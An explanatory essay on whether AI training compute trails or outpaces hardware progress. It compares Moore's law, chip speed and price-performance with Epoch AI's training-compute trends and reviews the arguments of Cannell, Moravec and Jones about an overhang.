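# Does AI training compute lag behind hardware progress, or run ahead of it?

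## The claim, and what is being compared

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Jacob Cannell (2022) argued in *Cumulative Optimization Power* that the graph of training compute is "delayed by a few years with respect to Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He reasoned that a new chip has to sell in quantity before it can change the size of a typical training run.

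But training compute seems to be growing faster than Moore's law would predict. The *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Frontier here means the top five models by training compute. Moore's law, under which transistor counts double every two years, implies growth by a factor of only 1.41 a year. In the time the largest training runs took to grow by a factor of about 10,000, transistor counts would have grown by a factor of about seven at that rate. The gap is not new, since a longer Epoch AI series, which starts in 2010 and includes vision models as well as language models, shows growth by a factor of 4.4 a year.

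Training compute grows much faster than transistor counts, but it could still trail them, because a developer can buy ten times as many chips as it did for its last model and still be buying a two-year-old design. Whether Cannell's claim conflicts with the growth figures depends on what "Moore's Law" and "delayed" mean.

### Operations, chips and training runs

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Manufacturers rate their chips in FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip can perform each second. Chips usually multiply and add in a single instruction, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts as two FLOP, as manufacturers do.

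Training compute also depends on the length of the numbers used. A chip typically processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, does not correct for this and counts an operation on short numbers the same as one on long numbers. A developer can therefore raise its training compute by switching to shorter numbers, without adding hardware.

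Training compute normally covers only the run that produced the final model, not failed runs, preliminary experiments or the later work of answering users' requests. Developers often do not publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from the model's design or the hardware. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three confidence classes, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. Its figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is in the least certain class because it depends on secondhand reports about the training hardware and duration. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 about two years, so one model's estimate cannot establish a lag of "a few years". A trend across many models is more reliable, provided that the errors are not all in the same direction.

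AI chips come in generations, each a new design that replaces the last. Nvidia, the main supplier, followed its Ampere generation with Hopper and then Blackwell. The H100, a Hopper chip, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and its computing capacity has become a unit of measurement. One H100-equivalent is about 1e15 (a quadrillion) FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into this unit by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, which usually gives the same ratios as 16-bit speeds.

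### What Moore's Law describes

Gordon Moore was directing research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made the forecast now called Moore's law. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) starts with cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more of them, so each becomes cheaper. Past a certain point, the crowded circuits fail so often in manufacture that each working component costs more again. The number of components that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for a decade, to 65,000 in 1975.

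Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth among three sources. Annual doubling since 1959 implied an increase of about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines on the silicon for about 32. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly the removal of wasted space between components. He thought that removing the remaining waste could add another factor of four at most, so he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This slower version is the one in common use. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject adds that the doubling comes with "minimal rise in cost".

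Discussions of Moore's Law often conflate it with transistor scaling, which means making transistors smaller so that more fit on the same area of silicon. Moore's Law is about the number of transistors on a chip, however that number is increased. By Moore's own breakdown, finer lines accounted for only about five of the first sixteen doublings.

In a popular version of Moore's law, computer performance doubles every 18 months. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* traces this version to Dave House, an Intel executive who combined the two-year doubling in transistor counts with the fact that transistors were also getting faster, and quotes Moore's denial that he ever gave the 18-month figure. For ordinary processors, the link between transistor count and speed weakened around 2006, with the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors could also run faster without the chip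 overheating. Transistor counts kept rising after it ended, but performance rose more slowly.

AI chips, by contrast, have gained performance faster than they have gained transistors. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on forecasting hardware, points to the move from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, which carry out many multiplications at once. Training a neural network consists largely of such multiplications, so a chip designed for them can do far more useful work with the same number of transistors. The series concludes that performance can improve much faster than transistor counts alone would suggest.

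Moore began from cost, but Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) reports that the cost per transistor levelled off around 2012 and has not followed the predicted decline since. It also reports that names such as "3-nanometer" no longer measure any part of a transistor, so they are a poor guide to how far transistor scaling has gone. The relevant measure for a developer is price-performance, the FLOP/s that one dollar of chip spending buys. Epoch AI finds that this has still improved by 49% a year since 2023, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

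Cannell uses "Moore's Law" loosely. His evidence for the delay is the peak speed of a new Nvidia generation, which came only partly from a higher transistor count. Testing his claim against transistor counts alone would therefore test something narrower than he had in mind.

### The four factors

The relation between chips and training compute is a multiplication, which Epoch AI uses to estimate the size of training runs:

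training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × training time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because a chip often waits for data from its own memory or from other chips across a network. The waiting is worse because memory has sped up less than arithmetic. Some parts of the work also do not divide neatly among thousands of chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the usual range for large training runs.

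Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s, for 90 days at 40% utilization. The chips have a combined peak of 1e19 FLOP/s, of which the run achieves 4e18 FLOP/s. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 3e25 FLOP. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP, roughly 16 times as much.

ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, is a real and much smaller case that shows where the growth can come from. OpenAI trained the large version for about 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an older Nvidia chip. A chip-day is one chip running for one day, so it combines the number of chips with the training time. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and estimated that the training used 8.1e21 FLOP.

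| | ImageGPT (2020) | Example run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-days | 2,500 | 900,000 | 360 |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.25e14 | 1e15 | 8 |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 8.1e21 | 3.1e25 | about 3,800 |

The example run is imaginary and ImageGPT was not the largest model of its day, so the ratios don't measure the actual trend. But they show that faster chips can account for only a modest part of a very large increase in compute. In Epoch AI's data on frontier models since 2018, peak speed per chip rose by a factor of 1.41 a year, while training compute rose by a factor of about 4.2. The 1.41 figure happens to match a doubling every two years, but it measures the speed of the chips used in training runs, not their transistor count.

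Transistor scaling directly affects only one factor in the multiplication, peak FLOP/s per chip. Smaller transistors let more arithmetic units fit on the same area of silicon, so the chip can perform more operations each second. They do not lengthen a training run, and they can lower utilization, because a chip with faster arithmetic spends more of its time waiting for data from memory. They affect the number of chips indirectly, by reducing the money or electricity needed for a given amount of computation, so that the same budget or power supply supports more of it. The monetary savings have weakened as the cost per transistor has levelled off.

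### What a lag could be

Training compute has grown faster than hardware, so it does not lag in growth rate, at least when the comparison is with a single chip. Training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year, while transistor counts, peak speed and price-performance have all grown much more slowly.

Cannell's wording instead suggests a time shift, so that the hardware curve, moved a few years later, should match the training compute curve. The shift can stay constant only if both curves grow at the same rate. Training compute grows fivefold each year, while transistor counts, doubling every two years, take 4.6 years to grow that much. Any lag behind transistor counts would therefore shrink by 3.6 years each year, and a three-year lag would be gone in about ten months.

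The length of a time shift is also hard to measure, because transistors per chip and FLOP per training run are different units. Someone has to choose the date at which the curves count as level, and that choice determines the length of the shift. This would be true even if both curves grew at the same rate, because delaying a curve by two years when it doubles every two years gives the same result as halving its values. Dating a delay requires recognizable events, such as the release of a chip and the first large training run that uses it.

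Chip age is the time between a chip's release and its use in training a model. A model trained in 2024 on chips released in 2022 has a chip age of two years, however fast training compute is growing. Part of that time is delivery delay, the months between a chip's sale and its operation in a data center. If peak speed rises by a factor of 1.41 each year, a two-year-old chip is half as fast as a new one, and growth in training compute at its recent pace makes up that difference in about five months. A chip age of two years is therefore compatible with the growth rates that seemed to contradict Cannell.

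Finally, training runs may lag in the sense that they use a small share of the installed base, meaning all the AI chips in operation at a given time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if the delivery delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. The five developers with the most computing capacity probably used less than half of what was running, and they divided that capacity between training, research and serving users. The example run's 10,000 chips would have been about 0.06% of an installed base of 16 million. Because this share is small, training compute can grow faster than the installed base for as long as developers can claim more of it.

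The main positions differ over that room for growth. Cannell thinks training compute trails the available hardware, so it will rise as developers put chips already on the market to use. Others read the growth rates as evidence that training compute has outrun hardware progress, because developers have bought many more chips and run them for longer. The third view is that chip supply determines how fast training compute can grow, and that training compute can outpace chip production only until the largest developers have taken most of the installed base.

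## The view that training compute trails the available hardware

Cannell cited the delay to defend his forecast of when AI would match the human brain. His method required training compute to keep growing, and one objection was that this growth might end with Moore's Law. He answered that developers were not yet using the newest chips, so training compute could keep rising for some years even if chips stopped improving.

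### Cannell's forecast

Cannell proposed that the abilities of a neural network, whether a brain or an AI system, are roughly proportional to the amount of computation it performs while learning. He estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 1e16 FLOP/s, or 1e25 FLOP over the first thirty years of life (roughly 1e9 seconds). GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3e23 FLOP to train. Chinchilla, a later model from DeepMind, took about 6e23 FLOP, about a seventeenth of his estimate for the brain.

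To estimate when AI would close that gap, he extended two trend lines from a survey of training compute, one for the unusually large runs at big technology companies. He adjusted both for the approaching end of some of the trends that make up Moore's Law. The extended lines reached human-level compute between 2026 and 2032, and he gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032.

From the survey, he concluded that training compute began to grow faster around 2010, and he attributed this to CUDA, software that let programmers use Nvidia's graphics processors for general computation. Nvidia had first released CUDA about three years earlier, in 2007, so this is an early example of a delay, though he did not present it as one.

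Trend lines of this kind reflect spending as well as hardware progress. Epoch AI projected training compute from a six-month doubling time, which it attributed to both cheaper computing and a growing willingness to spend. It did not expect its projections to be especially accurate, partly because Moore's Law might break down over the next few decades. Cannell considered the same risk and concluded that it was unlikely to matter before AI reached the level of the brain.

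### From the Hopper chip to a tenfold rise

Cannell accepted that a steady trend can end suddenly, as the rise in processor clock speeds did around 2006. He also thought that transistors were close to the practical minimum energy for reliable switching, about 1e-18 joules. But his forecast relied on chips that were already available or coming soon, since in 2022 Nvidia was about to release Hopper while developers were still using Ampere.

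He put Hopper's peak speed on low-precision numbers at 3.6e15 operations a second, against 6e14 for Ampere, and called this a gain of about seven times. The ratio of those speeds is six. He attributed the gain to more transistors, better arithmetic units and a switch to 8-bit numbers, and his factors for these multiply to 6.4. These differences are too small to affect his argument.

His next step was to ask how much of this hardware a run of 1e25 FLOP would need. He estimated less than 1,000 GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. The answer depends on the peak speed and on utilization, so it is worth working out for several cases:

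| Peak FLOP/s per chip | Utilization | GPU-years for 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6e15 (Cannell's figure) | 100% | 88 |
| 3.6e15 (Cannell's figure) | 40% | 220 |
| 2e15 (H100 on 8-bit numbers) | 40% | 400 |
| 1e15 (H100 on 16-bit numbers) | 40% | 790 |
| 1e15 (H100 on 16-bit numbers) | 30% | 1,060 |

Cannell's peak speed is nearly twice the 8-bit speed that an H100's usual rating implies. His estimate still holds in every case except the last, where it is off by 6%. He left a wide margin, since a developer would need only 9% of his quoted peak speed to finish within 1,000 GPU-years, or 90 days on about 4,100 chips. He priced an H100 at upwards of $10,000 a year, which makes the cost at least $10 million, and he allowed "a few tens of millions". Developers were already paying similar amounts to train large models.

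From this he concluded that typical training compute should rise about tenfold over the next few years as Nvidia sold Hopper chips in large numbers, even if Moore's Law had already ended. A developer that replaced each Ampere chip with a Hopper chip would get six or seven times as much compute, and could get the remaining factor of about 1.5 by buying a few more chips or training for longer.

Epoch AI attributes 40% of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips when it counts the ten largest models, and 48% when it counts the five largest. These are shares of exponential growth, so a typical tenfold rise in compute would involve 2.5 to 3 times as many chips. With peak speed per chip growing by a factor of 1.41 a year, faster chips would contribute a factor of only about 1.7 to that rise. Cannell was therefore relying on one generation of chips for a much larger part of the increase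 than faster chips had usually provided.

He also expected chip purchases to grow. He estimated that the AI industry had spent only a few tens of billions of dollars on hardware over the previous five years and could easily spend ten times as much over the next five. Nvidia's data center revenue was about $10 billion a year and growing by 80% annually, a rate that would take it to $300 billion by around 2028. He noted that owners keep their machines longer when hardware improves more slowly, as had already happened with bitcoin mining chips. If Moore's Law ended, developers would therefore accumulate chips that no new design had made obsolete.

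### What "a few years" measures

The length of the delay depends on the growth rate used to convert the unused speed into time. At a doubling every two years, a sevenfold gain takes 5.6 years. At the rate training compute has grown since 2010, a factor of 4.4 a year, it takes about 16 months. Cannell wrote that training compute was delayed "with respect to Moore's Law", and at that slower rate it is fair to describe the gap between Hopper and Ampere as several years. If Moore's Law means only transistor counts, the gap is about 1.4 years, because he attributed a factor of just 1.6 to the extra transistors.

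His evidence also comes from a single moment. Whenever a manufacturer announces a new generation of chips, every existing model has been trained on older ones, so there is always unused speed at that point. This supports a recurring delay between a chip's release and its use, but does not establish that the unused speed accumulates over generations, as it must if training compute is to fall further behind.

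Cannell thought Moore's Law was unlikely to block progress unless a global disaster completely disrupted the supply chains that feed into Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. This exception is broader than it appears, because the hardware that training compute was trailing in 2022 existed mostly as a design. Hopper had yet to go on sale, and developers had no stock of idle chips to draw on. The promised tenfold rise depended on factories producing the new chips in large numbers.

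Readers who replied to the essay mostly disputed its comparison with brains. One pointed out that PaLM, a Google language model, had used 2.6e24 FLOP and still seemed far below human ability. Cannell replied that his model predicted only a correlation between compute and intelligence, and that many systems would exceed the brain's training compute without matching its generality. Another reader objected to how he ranked a Minecraft-playing program against human players, and Cannell withdrew his claim that it played as well as an expert.

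The objection most relevant to delay came from a reader who expected developers to prefer small, specialized models because data was limited and small models were more practical and more profitable. If so, chip sales could rise tenfold while typical training runs stayed about the same size, because buyers would spread the chips over more projects. According to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, something similar had already happened in AI research.

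### Moravec's long stall

*Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) claims that the computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. Computers improved enormously over those decades, but the money available for each machine fell at about the same pace. MIPS are only loosely comparable to FLOP/s, because an instruction is any basic step a processor takes.

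| Period | Price of a typical AI research machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10,000,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1,000,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1995 | a few thousand dollars | 30 MIPS |
| 1997 | a few thousand dollars | over 100 MIPS |

Moravec attributed the expensive machines of the 1960s to defense money that followed the launch of Sputnik, and he dated the first funding cuts to the years after the Vietnam War. Meanwhile, AI researchers acquired many more computers. The field's total computing power kept growing, but it was divided among so many machines that each program gained almost nothing. Once the price of a machine stopped falling, around 1990, its speed began to double every year. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of his chart, continues the series to 1,000 MIPS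 in 2000, almost exactly ten doublings in ten years.

His figures support the stall only roughly. He estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every two years through the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s. At those rates, it grew by a factor of about 18,000 between 1965 and 1990, while the price of a research machine fell by a factor of roughly 3,000. Shrinking budgets would have absorbed most of the improvement, but a researcher in 1990 should still have had a machine about six times faster than the one in 1965.

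The speed of a single computer can also understate training compute, because learning programs can run on many machines at once. Moravec said he had run them on a few dozen workstations at once for weeks over the holidays, and that many others had done the same. Such a run could use dozens of times more computation than one desktop machine could perform in the same time.

Computer chess avoided the stall because it was prestigious. Computer companies lent it their most powerful machines, and researchers built special hardware for it. Deep Blue, the IBM system that beat the world champion in 1997, had chess chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, although its general-purpose part managed only about a thousand MIPS. *The big freeze* (Moravec, 1998) adds that petroleum exploration and intelligence gathering probably had access to the largest computers too, because the return on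 investment was high. These exceptions support Moravec's explanation, since fast hardware existed throughout the period and AI projects obtained it when somebody had a reason to pay.

### Median machines and the largest machines

The exceptions also expose a weakness in Moravec's argument. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether AI progress was supposed to depend on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one any AI researcher could use. If the median mattered, a funder could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. If the maximum mattered, Moravec had to show what that maximum was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

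Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that some leading researchers had not believed they needed one. Several AI laboratories did receive a Connection Machine, the CM-2 with 4,096 processors, but they made little use of it. In 1992 he tried to run his own robot mapping program on one. The processors communicated so slowly that, after half a dozen attempts to rearrange the program, he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk. In his experience, such special machines took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

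The reply answers the particular example better than the general objection. It explains how a machine that was large on paper could deliver little computing in practice, as happens today when utilization is low. But Moravec conceded that a few exceptional fields had supercomputers, and his figure of 1 MIPS is for typical researchers. Computing power could stall for them while growing steadily at the top, as it did in chess, so his history cannot show that the largest runs trailed the hardware.

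In the exchange, Moravec estimated that spending a hundred times more on each machine would make the hardware for human-level AI available about six years sooner. He imagined 1,000 researchers, each with a $100,000 workstation that ran at 100 MIPS, and assumed that human-level AI needed 100 million MIPS. If the cost of computing halved each year, workstations at that price would reach that speed in year 20. If the funder instead supported only ten researchers and gave each a $10 million supercomputer, the hardware would be ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, and said he was happy to wait for cheap computers around 2020 rather than campaign for a crash program.

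Another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a supercomputer to reproduce human intelligence. Moravec answered that the true cost would be hundreds of millions, and that few people outside the field thought the attempt would pay off. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, which governments largely ignored until the atomic bomb. He allowed that "Microsoft or someone else" might one day decide to give its researchers far more computing power.

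### Jones and the overhang

By 2020 there was clearly enough money for larger training runs. In July of that year Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, wrote in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that he feared AI was in an "overhang". He defined this as a period in which people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't, because nobody has realized that it is possible. When someone finally builds it, the system is much more capable than anyone expected. He thought GPT-3 would make companies realize that transformative AI was possible.

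Jones argued mostly from budgets. He estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labor. A company could scale it up by a factor of 100 for roughly $1 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought was much further from the market.

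Jones believed that computing could also become cheaper without any new chip. The $5 million estimate for GPT-3 assumed Nvidia V100 chips at $10,000 each, running at 30 trillion FLOP/s. A gaming card cost about $1,000 and had a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s on the multiplications that neural networks use. If each chip's price is spread over a year of use, a petaFLOP/s-day (1e15 FLOP/s for one day) costs about $1,000 on the V100 and $25 on the gaming card at its peak speed. GPT-3 took roughly 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days, which would have cost $90,000 at the lower price. Jones treated the $25 as a lower bound because he suspected that other bottlenecks made such efficiency impossible.

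Based on these estimates, he thought existing technology budgets could very soon support training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3's. He believed the managers who controlled those budgets still regarded language models as speculative research. A commenter on the post similarly argued that Google's AI laboratories had the resources but did not share OpenAI's belief that larger models would keep getting better.

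Of the obstacles Jones listed, the supply of chips is the most important here. He valued the V100s needed for a year-long GPT-3 run at about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data center sales. A run 100 times larger would have taken a full quarter's sales, and two companies could not have attempted it at the same time without waiting for more production. He recognized that such a run would be hard to arrange within months. Training compute in 2020 was therefore far below what the largest companies could pay for, but much closer to what they could have obtained. He also worried about connecting half a million chips in one network, and about research predicting that the benefits of scale would weaken at around 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days, only three times GPT-3's total.

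### What each version predicts

Jones made the boldest and most easily checked prediction, that companies such as Google and Facebook would undertake projects 100 times larger than GPT-3, "with timelines measured in months". Nine months later, nobody had announced one. He called his post "shrill" and said that reality had fallen well short of his fears. He still believed that much larger budgets were possible, but the people who controlled them had been harder to persuade than he had expected. PaLM used 2.6e24 FLOP, about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP, more than 1,000 times as much as GPT-3. The increase he thought affordable therefore took years, during which chips improved and manufacturers built many more of them, so it did not come simply from companies spending money they already had on existing chips.

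Cannell predicts a tenfold rise in training compute over "the next few years", which is slower than the existing trend of tenfold growth about every 19 months. If the rise came on time, that alone could not distinguish a backlog of unused hardware from ordinary growth. His claim that the rise would happen without further progress in chips is more informative, but nobody can observe this directly because chips went on improving. The proposed mechanism can still be tested. If it is right, large training runs should use chips that have been on the market for some time, and compute should jump as each generation reaches developers.

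Moravec expected AI to advance in step with the computers that researchers could afford. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he predicted that cheap machines would match the power of the human brain in the 2020s. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, reports that by 2009 he expected it to take another 20 or 30 years, apparently because costs had stopped falling so quickly. He estimated that a home computer then ran at about 10,000 MIPS, whereas yearly doubling from 1,000 MIPS in 2000 would have given about 500,000. However, Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and found recent hardware prices in line with Moravec's original estimates.

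Moravec's explanation of the stall has held up better than his dates, and it also applies when budgets grow. A project's available compute is proportional to price-performance multiplied by spending. From 1960 to 1990, spending per project fell almost as fast as price-performance rose, so AI programs got little benefit from better computers. If a developer doubles spending on its largest run each year while price-performance improves by the recent 49%, the compute for that run roughly triples annually. Its training compute outpaces the hardware for as long as the budget keeps growing.

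## The view that training compute has outrun hardware progress

On the usual reading of the data, training compute has outpaced hardware since about 2010. Some researchers doubted that this could last, and *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarizes two of their studies. Thompson and colleagues concluded in 2020 that progress was becoming infeasible because compute requirements were growing faster than hardware improved. Lohn and Musser concluded in 2022 that the growth was unsustainable and might already have begun to slow. They assumed that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, the fastest of the published estimates. Other estimates of the doubling time, for parts of the same decade, run to more than two years.

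### Doubling times since 1952

The 3.4-month figure comes from *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in 2018. They collected 15 well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were documented well enough to estimate it. Where a paper described the network in detail, they counted the operations in one training step and multiplied by the number of steps. Otherwise they estimated compute from the hardware and training time, usually assuming 33% utilization. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network that trained on two gaming cards for five or six days in 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days.

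Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, training compute rose by a factor of 300,000, or about 18 doublings. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for compute estimates accurate within a factor of 2 or 3. An error of that size amounts to at most about one and a half doublings, so it hardly affects the growth rate. Their choice of systems affects it much more. A later addendum by other OpenAI researchers added ten older results and found a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law.

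Sevilla and colleagues compiled a larger sample of 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. To be included, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance, such as 1,000 citations or historical significance. The researchers used their own judgment for systems from 2020 onward, because these had had little time to collect citations. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against publication date, then repeated the fit 1,000 times on resampled data to see how much the line varied.

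"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" estimates that training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010, based on only 19 systems. From 2010 it doubled every 5.7 months across 72 systems of ordinary size. The paper treats 16 unusually large models separately, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, and compute for these doubled every 9.9 months. The researchers first picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that gave the same division, and said they were not confident in it.

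Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) updates that work with 333 estimates for models released since 2010. It defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest when it was released. The current figure of 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, applies to the five largest language models since 2020.

| Source | Period | Sample | Doubling time | Growth per year |
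|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, addendum | 1959–2012 | Older headline results | about 24 months | 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | 19 milestone systems | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | 15 well-known results | 3.4 months | 11× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | 72 systems of ordinary size | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2015–2022 | 16 unusually large systems | 9.9 months | 2.3× |
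| Epoch AI | 2010–2024 | 333 notable models | 5.9 months | 4.1× |
| Epoch AI | 2018–2024 | Ten largest models | 5.8 months | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI | since 2020 | Five largest language models | 5.2 months | 5× |

The figures for the years before 2010 seem to conflict with the stall Moravec described. At a doubling every 21 months, training compute would have grown more than 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, when by his account AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS. Both can be roughly true, since his figure is for a single typical machine. But 19 systems spread over 58 years are thin evidence, and OpenAI's researchers aimed only for the right order of magnitude in the older results. The claim that training compute once kept pace with Moore's law is therefore less well supported than the claim that it later pulled ahead.

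### Why the estimates differ

Sevilla and colleagues checked whether their larger sample would reproduce OpenAI's result over the same years. Across their 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero, another DeepMind game-playing program, which appeared in December 2017, training compute doubled every 3.7 months, in agreement with OpenAI's result. It doubled every 4.5 months across the systems after AlphaZero, but every 5.7 months over the whole period from 2012 to 2022, which is slower than in either part.

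This is because the two fitted lines do not meet. The earlier one ends at about 1e21 FLOP, and the later one starts at about 5e19, twenty times lower. OpenAI's period ended during a burst of exceptionally expensive projects, so a line fitted to that period is steeper than the longer trend. Sevilla and colleagues prefer to attribute the difference to a separate class of large models with much bigger budgets, which OpenAI's analysis mixed with the rest, but they acknowledge that a single trend that slowed after 2017 would also fit the data.

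Looking only at record-holders makes this problem worse. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The record doubled every few months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, but a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Most developers had not changed pace that sharply. AlphaGo Zero had an unusually large budget and raised the record early, which made the trend before it steeper and the trend after it flatter.

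An exceptional record also keeps other models from counting as record-setters. Sevilla and colleagues count seven record-setting systems between 2016 and 2022, but nine if they leave out AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master. With so few points, the estimated doubling time is very uncertain. For the seven systems, its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 19.3 months, which includes every post-2010 rate in the table.

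Epoch AI uses the ten largest models partly because a group is less sensitive to one outlier. Its estimated growth rate for 2010–2024 stays between 5.15× and 5.44× a year for any group size from five to twenty. Including the Go programs still lowers the recent rate from 4.2× to 3.3× a year. Epoch AI leaves them out because most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data, and most models aren't trained that way.

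The choice of start date can distort growth rates in the same way. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year between 2017 and 2024, but these models started far below the largest systems in other fields and spent the first few years catching up. After they reached the frontier around mid-2020, growth slowed to about 5× a year. Epoch AI estimates 10.9× a year for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone, but the interval is wide (4× to 63×) because there are only five of them. For all of OpenAI's top models, the estimate is 5.3× a year.

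The broader samples support growth of 4× to 5× a year since 2010, and the 3.4-month doubling describes a short burst within that period. Even the slowest rate that Sevilla and colleagues found after 2010, 2.3× a year for the unusually large models, is well above the 1.41× implied by Moore's law. The studies therefore disagree only about how much faster training compute has grown than hardware.

Epoch AI also finds that growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018. It suggests, without much confidence, that earlier machine learning experiments were small relative to the computing power available. Developers could therefore expand quickly by buying more existing hardware, until runs passed about 1e22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. If so, training compute grew fastest because it had been lagging behind hardware. This agrees with Jones and Cannell that training compute started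 out behind, although under this explanation the lag came more from small budgets than from the time new chips take to spread.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI breaks down the growth in training compute since 2018 into the factors that multiply to produce it. For the ten largest models, the number of chips grew 1.69× a year, peak speed per chip 1.41× and training time 1.53×. Multiplied together, these give 3.65× a year, somewhat below the 4.17× that Epoch AI measures directly.

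Most of the gap comes from missing data. Developers disclose the number of chips for some models and the training time for others, so each trend is based on a different set of models. When Epoch AI multiplies the three factors for each model that has data on all three, the product grows by 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement. Rising utilization may also explain a little of the gap. Among the 22 models with a utilization estimate, it rose by about 1.1× a year, which would bring the product of the separate trends to 4.0×.

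None of these totals reaches 5×. They describe the ten largest models of any kind since 2018, whereas the 5× figure describes the five largest language models since 2020. For those, Epoch AI separately estimates, from 38 models, that training time grew by 1.4× a year. If peak speed per chip kept rising by 1.41× a year, the number of chips must have grown by about 2.5× a year to account for the rest of the 5× growth.

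| Factor | Ten largest models since 2018 | Share of growth | Fivefold growth since 2020 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% | 2.5× (remainder) | 58% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41× | 27% | 1.41× (assumed) | 21% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 33% | 1.4× | 21% |
| Product | 3.65× | 100% | 5× | 100% |

The 2.5× figure is calculated by dividing by the other factors, so it includes any error in them and any gain in utilization. The direction is plausible, since Epoch AI attributes 48% of the growth among the five largest models to more chips, which at fivefold annual growth would mean about 2.2× as many chips each year.

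Because the factors multiply, each factor's share in the table is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. On the same page as its 1.4× figure, Epoch AI says that longer training time accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute. That share refers to growth since 2018 and follows from the older estimate of 1.53× a year. For recent language models, whose training compute grows 5× a year, longer runs account for 21% of the growth at the 1.4× rate, and 25% at 1.5×, the top of the 90% interval. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year.

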